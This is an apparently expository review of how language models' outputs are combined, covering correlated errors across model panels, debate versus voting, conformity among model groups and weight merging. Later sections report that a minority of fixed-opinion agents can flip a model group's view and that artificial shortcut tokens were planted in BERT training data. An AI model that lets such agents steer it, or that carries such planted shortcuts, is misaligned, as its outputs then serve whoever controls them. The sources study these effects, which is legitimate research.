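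In Kohli's study, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The models' answers were judged against the majority choice of 100 human annotators, who may have been mistaken in some of these cases.

More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. They report that Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025. One likely reason is that good models rarely miss easy questions, so most of their errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In Kohli's data, a panel of the best model from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93, below the 2.09 that the formula gives for seven models with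 the full panel's average correlation.

Mixing models is still better than sampling one model repeatedly if the models are about equally good. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams made up of copies of just one of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found that a varied group beat repeated samples of one model when the models were of similar quality.

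But a mixed panel often fails to beat its best member. No mixture in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study did, and Kohli's panel barely did, scoring 72.0% against 71.8% for its best judge. On Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% while the best model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. To use the best model instead of a panel, a company has to know which one it is, and that requires questions with known answers.

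Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected models by how they write. They measured similarity by compressing pairs of responses to the same prompts, because texts with a common structure take up less space when compressed together. Five-model panels chosen for dissimilar text gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable random panels. That is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key, but most of the shared errors remained.

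Averages over pairs can also understate how often every model in a panel is wrong at once. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Voting therefore could not have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate it.

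### Are the questions just hard?

Models might fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, not because they share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed benchmark data with a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty. Most of the excess agreement between language models then disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found a similar result on 27,842 questions. One measure of shared failure had a median of 0.498, but after adjusting for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. In a new test of ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained.

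But these studies infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will hide the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, because some of these got the supposedly hard questions right. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

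Kohli avoided the circularity by using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Even when divided into ten levels, difficulty left at least 66% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters unexplained. This is better evidence of shared flaws, although models may be misled by different questions from those that divide people.

Explaining why the copies' errors are correlated doesn't make their votes any more useful. In the 72% example, difficulty explains all of the correlation, and the vote still fails. Fortuna and Bertalanič found nearly the same situation in real models. Once they accounted for each model's average error on a question, the errors of its copies were practically uncorrelated, yet teams of 30 reduced error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies had also had no consistent bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

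A majority vote can still work on hard questions. If each copy is right 55% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority vote of many copies will almost certainly be right. The vote fails when each copy is more likely to choose the wrong answer, either because the question's wording is misleading or because the training data contained a falsehood. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since a model trained differently may avoid the falsehood but still be misled by the wording.

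### Forty copies, one number

Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* describes a November 2026 experiment that shows how hard it is for copies to be independent. The project, which is built by instances of Claude, asked forty fresh instances of one Claude model for a whole number from 1 to 100. All forty said 37. It then gave other groups of forty instances different instructions or materials.

| Instructions and materials | Most common answers | Different numbers |
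| --- | --- | --- |
| Just answer | 37 (40 times) | 1 |
| Give the answer most others will give | 42 (37 times) | 2 |
| Give an answer few others will give | 60 (18 times) | 14 |
| The same, with a warning that surroundings are shared | 58 and 86 (9 times each) | 14 |
| The same, with a private token | none more than twice | 32 |
| The same, with a name | none more than 3 times | 35 |
| The same, with a shuffled list | none more than 3 times | 31 |
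| The same, with tools | none more than 4 times | 33 |

Most instances that had to avoid picking the same number looked for a source of randomness. They found a session identifier in their surroundings and converted it to a number by hand, but all forty had the same identifier, and 18 of them arrived at 60. Instances that knew their surroundings were shared still clustered, only on other numbers. Giving each instance something the others lacked, such as a name or a private token (its own string of characters), did work. The instances then spread out about as well as forty rolls of a hundred-sided die, which produce 33 different numbers on average.

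The same thing happened when the first group had to pick one of twelve projects to work on that night. All forty picked the same one. A company that splits research among copies without assigning topics could therefore pay for the same work many times.

However, making answers differ doesn't make them better when copies are judging a claim rather than picking a number. A private token, for example, contains no information about whether a drug will win approval. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied, changed a team's error by about 1% at most. In Kohli's panel, a higher temperature left the effective number at 2.17. Agreement among copies doesn't mean much unless they have different evidence or analyse it in different ways.

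### How much weight should a copy get?

If every copy has its own vote, anyone can gain influence by running more copies. Suppose one agent gives the drug a 0.3 chance of approval and another gives it 0.8. The owner of the second agent replaces it with nine copies, which all report 0.8. Nobody has learned anything about the drug, but an equal-weight average rises from 0.55 to 0.75, an equal-weight geometric pool rises from 0.57 to 0.76, and the multiplicative pool rises from 0.63 to 0.99999.

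A sensible requirement is that splitting an agent into identical copies should not change the pooled result. We can call this cloning invariance. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove a more general version for the geometric pool in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. An agent can be split into any number of parts without changing the result, as long as the parts' weights add up to the agent's original weight and their beliefs pool back to its original belief. For example, an agent at 0.8 with a weight of one half could become two agents at 0.9 and 0.64, each with a weight of one quarter. Their odds are 9 and 16/9, and the square root of the product is 4, which corresponds to the original probability of 0.8.

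The linear pool works the same way, except that the parts' probabilities must average to the original one. Both pools therefore satisfy the requirement if the company assigns weights to sources and divides each source's weight among its copies. They violate it if the company gives every report equal weight. A majority vote with one vote per copy also violates it, as do the plain and prior-corrected multiplicative pools, because they give every report full weight.

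Once the copies have read different things, keeping their total weight fixed would waste evidence. Suppose ten copies start from a prior of 0.2. Nine read the same trial report, one reads a separate factory inspection, and all ten arrive at 0.5. If the two documents are independent evidence, the right answer is 0.8, which is the prior-corrected product of one 0.5 for each document. Averaging the ten probabilities gives 0.5, and treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence gives more than 0.99999.

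So a company should first group the copies by what they have read. It can then average the log-odds within each group, which reduces random noise, and combine the groups' credences with the prior-corrected product.

Often the evidence overlaps only in part, or copies misread different documents in the same way. If the errors in their log-odds follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the company can use an exact rule. It adds up how far each of the n copies has moved from the prior in log-odds, divides the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and adds the result to the prior's log-odds. The divisor is the same as in the effective number, but here ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors once we know the true answer. At ρ = 0 the rule is the prior-corrected product, and at ρ = 1 it is the geometric pool. For two reports of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.86.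 The right answer would be 0.8 if the copies shared the same evidence and 0.94 if their evidence were separate.

A developer can estimate this correlation from past questions, but only from those where the copies also read different documents. If the copies had all read the same text, the correlation would look too high, and each copy's findings would get too little weight.

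## Does discussion between models lead them to the truth?

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them to a vote doesn't help much. Discussion might help more, because an agent that reads another's reasoning can notice an error in that reasoning or in its own. Researchers call the usual method multi-agent debate, although the agents don't have to take opposite sides.

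### How a debate runs

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a typical procedure with five copies of one model:

1. Each agent answers the question separately.
2. Software shows each agent the question again, along with the others' latest responses and its own. It asks the agent to use these opinions "carefully as additional advice" and give a final answer.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, and step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
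4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Two rounds of debate take 15 responses, while a simple vote takes five. A "sparse" version of debate uses less computation because each agent reads only some of the others' responses. In a centralized version, one agent reads all the responses and writes the updated answer.

Because a debate ends with a vote, it can beat a single agent even if the discussion adds nothing. Choi and colleagues therefore also took a vote after step 1, before any discussion. They tested two small models on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgments of which text is more helpful or less harmful. The table shows average accuracy.

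| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, sparse | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, centralized | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting scored highest for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But Qwen's lead from voting comes mostly from the arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. So the results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote for these models, and weaker evidence that it makes their answers worse.

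Some of the large gains earlier studies reported from debate may have come from how software read the models' answers. Choi and colleagues tested debate and voting on a set of school maths problems. When they used the answer-reading software from an earlier debate paper, debate appeared to do better, scoring 75.3% to voting's 67.0%. When they then told agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

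### Why belief in the truth may not move

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem, which we can illustrate with balls in an urn. Suppose three identical agents each have an urn with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. Each agent then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its own urn for each one.

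| Correct answers | Probability | Correct balls in each urn | New belief in the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives 0.6, the same as before. The same holds for any number of balls. If an urn holds S balls and a share p of them are correct, and the agent adds n balls of which a share p are correct on average, the expected new share is (pS + pn)/(S + n) = p. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. A particular debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average these movements cancel out.

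Discussion can also make the final vote slightly worse. Before the debate, a vote of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time. Afterwards, all three urns have shifted in the same direction, and a new vote is right 64.2% of the time.

If the agents start with different beliefs, they move closer together but their average doesn't change. Suppose two instances have credences of 0.3 and 0.8 that the drug will be approved, each based on an urn of ten balls. After one exchange, their expected credences are about 0.34 and 0.76, which still average 0.55.

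The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- An agent's belief in the truth equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if all the agents are identical and read each other.
- Every answer counts equally, however confident or well argued it is.
- Agents only count answers and never check the reasoning.
- An agent with a belief of 0.6 gives the right answer 60% of the time, instead of always giving the answer it finds most likely.

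The last assumption matters even if the agents don't really argue. If all three adopted the majority answer, each would be right 64.8% of the time instead of 60%. Choi and colleagues tried a milder version, with agents adopting the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised Qwen's two-round average to 76.3%, still just below the vote without debate.

The measurements fit the theorem only partly. The agents' average accuracy barely changed between the first and fifth rounds on most benchmarks, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 54% after one round, compared with 81% for agents working alone. The theorem doesn't predict this loss, so something about reading the other responses must have made these agents worse at arithmetic.

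Choi and colleagues also ran a test that used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. The method only works when the answer is already known, but the result shows how much debate could improve if agents revised only their wrong answers.

### How debate could beat a vote

One reply is that a single good answer can outweigh several bad ones. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, summarize a 2025 argument by Hu and colleagues, who drop the assumption that every answer counts equally. In their model, a hidden concept, such as the right way to understand the problem, generates the agents' responses. An agent reads the responses and infers which concept best explains them all. Suppose four agents give vague wrong answers, each 1.2 times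 as likely under a mistaken concept as under the true one, and a fifth gives a clear derivation that is ten times as likely under the true concept. Together, the responses favour the true concept by 10/1.2⁴ ≈ 4.8 to one, although a vote would go 4–1 against the right answer.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, debate can be right more often than the initial vote. Their proof assumes that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than it fits any other, and that responses are independent once the concept is known. Independence is doubtful for copies of one model. A persuasive wrong derivation would also spread in the same way as a correct one, so the proof helps only if agents can tell good reasoning from bad.

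Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed both the starting answers and the way agents weigh them. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible, rather than five random ones. The debate is still a martingale, but it has a different starting point. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer rose from 79% to 91%. Yet average accuracy on six benchmarks was only about 0.7 points higher than with a plain vote, and the gain for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 point. The agents evidently failed to recognize many of the extra correct answers. Choosing for variety can also do harm by replacing several copies of a correct majority answer with rare mistakes.

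Their second change was to have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10, after training them to report it accurately and to use other agents' reports. This also drops the assumption that every answer counts equally. In the urn example, if a correct answer added two balls and a wrong answer added one, the expected belief in the truth would rise from 0.6 to 0.66. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the truth rises whenever confident answers are more likely to be right.

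With both changes, Qwen's accuracy rose to 76.0%, from 74.3% for a plain vote, and Llama's rose to 70.8%, from 68.5%. Part of Llama's gain came from the training itself, since similarly trained agents with no reward for accurate confidence scored 70.0%. The main comparison also uses an unweighted vote. If confident answers are more likely to be right, weighting votes by confidence could improve accuracy without any discussion.

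Agents can also learn to check each other's reasoning. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the urn model by letting each agent add balls based on its own critique of what it has read. If an agent adds one such ball per round, and the ball is correct 80% of the time, the expected belief in the truth rises from 0.6 to (3 + 1.8 + 0.8)/9 ≈ 0.622 after one round and to about 0.636 after two. The gain shrinks because each new ball makes less difference in a fuller urn. The agents also become more alike as they read the same responses, so the final vote corrects fewer errors. These effects could explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two of debate.

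To improve the critiques, Liu and colleagues had a model solve each maths problem several times, then showed it two of its solutions, usually with different answers. They rewarded it when its final answer was right. Before this training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points below their initial vote on four maths benchmarks. Afterwards, debate scored 61.6%, which was 4.9 points above the vote. For two smaller models, the advantage of debate grew from 0.1 to 3.5 points and from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

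This is the largest gain over a vote among these replies, and it supports the idea that debate works when agents are good critics. But a vote among more samples of the same trained model did better, scoring 65.0% with 32 samples per question on three of the benchmarks and four samples per question on the other. One round of debate needs only ten responses, though each agent must also read the others' answers. A fair test would give voting and debate the same amount of computing power.

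Yoa and colleagues instead reduced the number of debates. In their system, a leader first answers alone, and its answer stands if the model gave its tokens high probability. Otherwise a second agent challenges the answer, and others may support it or offer expert advice until the leader is confident. Only the leader revises its answer, so the agents no longer play identical roles and the theorem's first assumption need not hold. The table compares the methods on two sets of maths problems and gives the average number of tokens per problem.

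| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy | Tokens | GPT-4.1-mini, harder problems, accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 | 79.8% | 1,600 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 | 84.7% | 11,700 |
| Debate of three | 74.8% | 11,800 | 86.4% | 29,100 |
| Debate only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 | 86.6% | 2,600 |

Adaptive debate's main advantage is that it used less than a quarter of the tokens of a vote. On the first set, it scored only 0.8 points higher than the vote, or four problems out of 500. The method relies on the leader being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In 2,000 answers, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when every token in its answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when any token's probability was below 0.5. But if all copies are confident in the same falsehood, the leader never consults the others.

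### Agreement by averaging

Agents can always reach agreement by averaging their credences, but that doesn't make the agreed credence right. In the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its credence with a weighted average of its own and those of the agents it listens to. Suppose instance A starts at 0.3 and gives equal weight to both credences, while instance B starts at 0.8 and gives its own three quarters of the weight. After one round their credences are 0.55 and 0.675, and after two they are 0.61 and 0.64. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, and both credences approach 0.63.

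Such a group always converges if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and each keeps some weight on its own view. But where it converges depends on how much weight each agent gives each view. If A instead gave its own credence three quarters of the weight and B split the weight equally, they would converge on 0.47, even though the evidence would be the same.

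The final credence is a weighted average of the starting credences, so it has the same faults as any linear pool, such as failing to add up separate evidence. A large group can come close to the truth if its members' errors are independent and cancel out, but only if influence isn't concentrated in a few agents.

Agreement through copying can be less reliable than a majority vote. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that the voter model can describe consensus among language models. In the basic version, one randomly chosen agent at a time copies another's opinion. If 60 of 100 agents start out correct, an immediate majority vote gives the right answer. Copying doesn't change the share of correct opinions on average, so the same group ends up unanimously right 60% of the time and unanimously wrong 40% of the time.

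In some models of discussion, disagreement can last forever. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, for example, each agent always gives some weight to its starting view. If our two instances give equal weight to their own starting view and the other's current view, they settle at 0.47 and 0.63. If the second instance instead gives its starting view three times as much weight as the first's current view, they settle at 0.51 and 0.73.

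*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to find errors in reasoning about images. Three judges score each step on whether the image supports it, whether it follows logically and whether it is relevant. The formula then moves the scores closer together. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77, which are still too far apart, so the system rejects the step. It accepts a step with three scores of 0.7, although its original scores have the same average. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.95 points across six benchmarks.

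Sinha and colleagues say the adjustment never changes the average score, but this is guaranteed only if all the judges are equally attached to their own scores. In the last two-instance example, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.62 because the more stubborn instance has more influence. Stubbornness therefore helps accuracy only if the more stubborn instance is also better informed.

### Do newer models follow the crowd?

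The experiments comparing debate with voting used small or older models. Choi and colleagues also tested three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, where voting averaged 83.4% and three rounds of debate averaged 82.8%. With GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary debate beat voting on hard maths problems (see the table above) but lost by 1.6 points on an easier set. These results don't show whether voting still beats debate with the frontier models of 2026. Stronger models may be better at checking arguments, which would favour debate, but their first answers are also better, which leaves fewer errors for debate to correct.

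There is evidence on a related question, how readily newer models follow others. In the classic experiments on conformity, in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that the participants went along with the group in about 32% of the trials where it was wrong.

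*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 families. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then answered a multiple-choice question whose options were its favourite word, another word and two fillers. In some trials, the prompt said that other participants had all picked whichever of the two main words the model chose less often on its own. The table shows how much more often the models chose that word when they saw ten participants pick it.

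| Word paired with the model's favourite | Average increase |
| --- | --- |
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with some shared meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words that the models often wrote themselves, a single other participant produced an increase of 22 points. The effect grew with the number of participants up to five, then stayed about the same. With ten participants, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

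No option in this test was simply wrong, and following others may be sensible when several words fit. The models also resisted words that changed the meaning of the sentence. But they were easiest to sway toward options they already found plausible, and on hard questions the most common wrong answer is often one of those. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that someone could move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. Their test doesn't measure whether models would keep a correct answer after reading the arguments on both sides.

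### Consensus among a thousand agents

In a larger group, following the majority can turn a small initial lead into unanimity. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of up to 1,000 copies of the same model in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

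For almost all ten models, one formula described the results:

probability of choosing the first option = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents who favour the first option minus the share who favour the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random.

Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so m = 0.2. If β is 2, an agent has a 69% chance of choosing that option, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must reach roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

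More capable models generally had a stronger majority force. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the force weakened as the group grew, which limited how many agents could agree. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000.

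Researchers disagree about why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the formula and concluded that agents have trouble seeing a narrow majority in a long list. In its tests, agents always followed a majority of 75% to 25%, whatever the group's size. But De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had found that the models counted about equally well in short and long lists, so they attributed the weakening to the social setting in the prompt.

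There was no right answer for these groups to find. Which option won depended on the random start and a few early choices, so agreement among all 1,000 agents was no more informative than a coin toss. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment also left out rewards, consequences and differences in what the agents knew. The experiment shows that capable models can agree without evidence, but not that they would ignore evidence if they had it.

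*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up preprints suggest models' tendency to conform can lead them to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied the effect on values in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment. They added a number h to the formula to represent a model's own preference, so that βm becomes β(m + h). A preference therefore has the same effect as a larger majority on its side.

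A strong enough majority can override this preference. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2, so an agent chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split. If most of the group starts with the opposite opinion, the formula predicts that about 94% can keep holding it for a long time. When β is 2, the opposite opinion can persist like this only if h is below about 0.27. Above that value, the group returns to the preferred opinion.

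In simulations with 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between defining gender by self-identification and by biological sex always settled on self-identification. When about 90% of the copies started out favouring biological sex, almost every group kept that view. But the groups always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. The less preferred opinion could persist in more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, compared with about 60% for the Gemini models and 30% for the ChatGPT models.

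De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call an outcome "misaligned" if it differs from the one the group chooses when it starts evenly split. The term doesn't imply that the outcome is unsafe or that the group's preferred one is right. The greater concern is that outsiders could control the result. In one simulation, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined 50 ordinary ones and flipped the group's view on gender, and the group kept its new view after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents produced only a temporary change.

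Testing each copy alone wouldn't reveal this, since every copy would still show its usual preference. But the agents saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments and no record of what they had thought before. A group that remembered its original reasons might be less likely to change its preference.

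## What happens to conflicting beliefs when weights are averaged?

Unlike voting and debate, merging changes the models' weights, so it can reconcile variants whose training differed. Suppose a base model gives our drug a 0.2 chance of approval. A company fine-tunes one variant on trial records and another on the regulator's past decisions, and they give 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. To merge them into a single model, the company does arithmetic on billions of weights without knowing which ones affect this forecast.

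### Three ways to merge

Weight averaging takes the average of the variants' fine-tuning updates (their changes from the base model) and adds it to the base. Task arithmetic adds the updates in full, or multiplies their sum by a common factor first. A method called TIES works in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each update and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining increases and the remaining decreases, and choose the direction with the larger total.
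3. Average the changes that go in the chosen direction and ignore the others.

The table applies these methods to three weights in a merge of three variants. In the TIES column, the first step drops the change of −0.01.

| What the variants did | A | B | C | Average | Sum | TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All raised the weight | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
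| They disagreed | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.003 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Only B changed it | 0 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Averaging almost cancels the conflicting changes and cuts the change only B made to a third. Adding keeps B's change at full size but triples the change all three made. TIES avoids both problems, but where the variants disagree it keeps A's change in full, even though B and C both moved the weight the other way. It does so because A's change is larger, which may only mean that A trained for longer.

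### Why the parents need a common base

Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network doesn't change what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of just ten units has more than three million possible orders. Song and Zheng explain that two networks trained separately will almost certainly order their units differently, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. The result can be useless even if the two networks behave identically. Variants fine-tuned from one base model avoid this problem because each unit largely keeps its original role.

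Distance matters as well. Training tries to minimize a measure of error called the loss. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for two trained models whose weights are a distance d apart:

loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + (L/8) × d²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. The bound is small for fine-tuned variants because they usually stay close together.

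### From weights to probabilities

We can connect merging to the pooling rules by treating the model as linear, since a curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range. Suppose the log-odds of approval change linearly with the weights throughout a region around the base model that contains both variants. The base model's log-odds are −1.39. The first variant's update adds 0.54, which brings the probability of approval to 0.3, and the second's adds 2.77, which brings it to 0.8. Merging the two updates in any combination then shifts the log-odds by the same combination of 0.54 and 2.77.

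| Merge | Log-odds | Credence | Matching pooling rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the updates | −1.39 + 3.31/2 = 0.27 | 0.57 | Geometric pool |
| Two thirds of the sum | −1.39 + 3.31 × 2/3 = 0.82 | 0.69 | Rule for correlated errors, ρ = 0.5 |
| Full sum | −1.39 + 3.31 = 1.93 | 0.87 | Prior-corrected product, with a prior of 0.2 |

Averaging gives the geometric pool because adding the mean of the two shifts to the base gives the mean of the variants' log-odds. Adding both shifts in full gives the prior-corrected product because the base is counted only once. The common factor in task arithmetic scales the summed shifts, as the divisor 1 + (n − 1)ρ does in the rule for copies with correlated errors. A developer who tunes that factor is in effect estimating how much the variants' evidence overlaps.

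This is only an approximation, and it also assumes that each shift reflects the strength of the evidence behind it. That may not be true, because fine-tuning often goes through the same text several times. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on news articles. After five passes, the model gave a typical token in those articles about 2.5 times the probability that the base model gave it. After 20 passes, the figure was about ten times, even though the extra passes contained no new evidence.

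### How good is the approximation?

The same experiments allow a rough test. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned up to four copies of GPT-2, each on about 3,000 texts, including 1,000 shared by all the copies, and then averaged the copies' weights. They measured memory by dividing the base model's probability for a typical token by the tested model's. A ratio of 1 means the tested model remembers the text no better than the base model, and a lower ratio means stronger memory. Before merging, each copy scored about 0.22 on texts it was trained on and about 1.5 on texts that only another copy was trained on.

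A geometric pool of two copies would multiply 0.22 by 1.5 and take the square root, which gives 0.57. It would then rescale all token probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling can only raise the probabilities, so 0.57 is the highest ratio a geometric pool could give. The table compares these limits with the measured ratios.

| Copies merged | Read by one copy, limit | Read by one copy, measured | Read by all, limit | Read by all, measured |
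| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The merged models stay within the limit on texts that one copy had read but slightly exceed it on texts that every copy had read. With four copies, the merged model gives a typical token about 9% less probability than any geometric pool of its parents could. So the approximation isn't exact even for a small model, although the error here is modest.

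Results for individual questions also look roughly like pooling. *Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (2024) merged a maths model with a coding model. When both parents answered a question correctly, the merged model usually did too. When both were wrong, so was the merged model, with a few exceptions. A geometric pool can also get such questions right, since two parents can favour different wrong answers and both rank the right one second. When only one parent was right, the merged model was more likely to be right than wrong in maths, but not on a programming test.

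Some researchers have changed fine-tuning to keep a model's outputs linear in its weights. According to *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), this reduces interference when the models are merged. That suggests ordinary fine-tuning departs from linearity enough to affect merging. The linear approximation fails completely in some merges of heavily trained models, discussed below.

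### What the parents share survives

The GPT-2 results also match the main finding of Zaman and colleagues, that merging preserves what the parents share and erodes what only one of them knows. As the number of merged copies rose to four, the ratio for shared texts rose only from 0.22 to 0.24, while the ratio for texts that only one copy had read rose from 0.22 to 0.76. A geometric pool would do much the same, because the average moves as far as the parents do when they all move by the same amount, but only a quarter as far when just one of four moves.

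Zaman and colleagues showed the effect more directly by planting shortcuts in BERT, another early language model. They trained BERT models to judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative, and in part of the training data they added artificial tokens that revealed the answer. Under one rule, one token marked negative reviews and another marked positive ones. Under a different rule, the answer depended on which token came first. They trained each model until it could use its shortcut at least 95% of the time.

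Averaging two models with different shortcuts removed both shortcuts, but the merged model could still judge ordinary reviews. When the two models instead had one shortcut in common and one each of their own, the common shortcut survived with a small drop in accuracy, and the other two faded.

Averaging the weights of six models that had each learned a different shortcut removed the shortcuts almost entirely. The merged model's accuracy on each shortcut was around chance, and it did slightly better on ordinary reviews than the original six. A single model trained on all the data still learned most of the shortcuts. Averaging weights is therefore not a substitute for training one model on all the data.

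Zaman and colleagues suggest that models keep shared knowledge in similar places. They estimated which weights mattered most for each skill in two pairs of models. On a scale where 1 means both models in a pair rely on the same weights, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the shared skill of judging reviews, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts that differed between the models. That difference is fairly small, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

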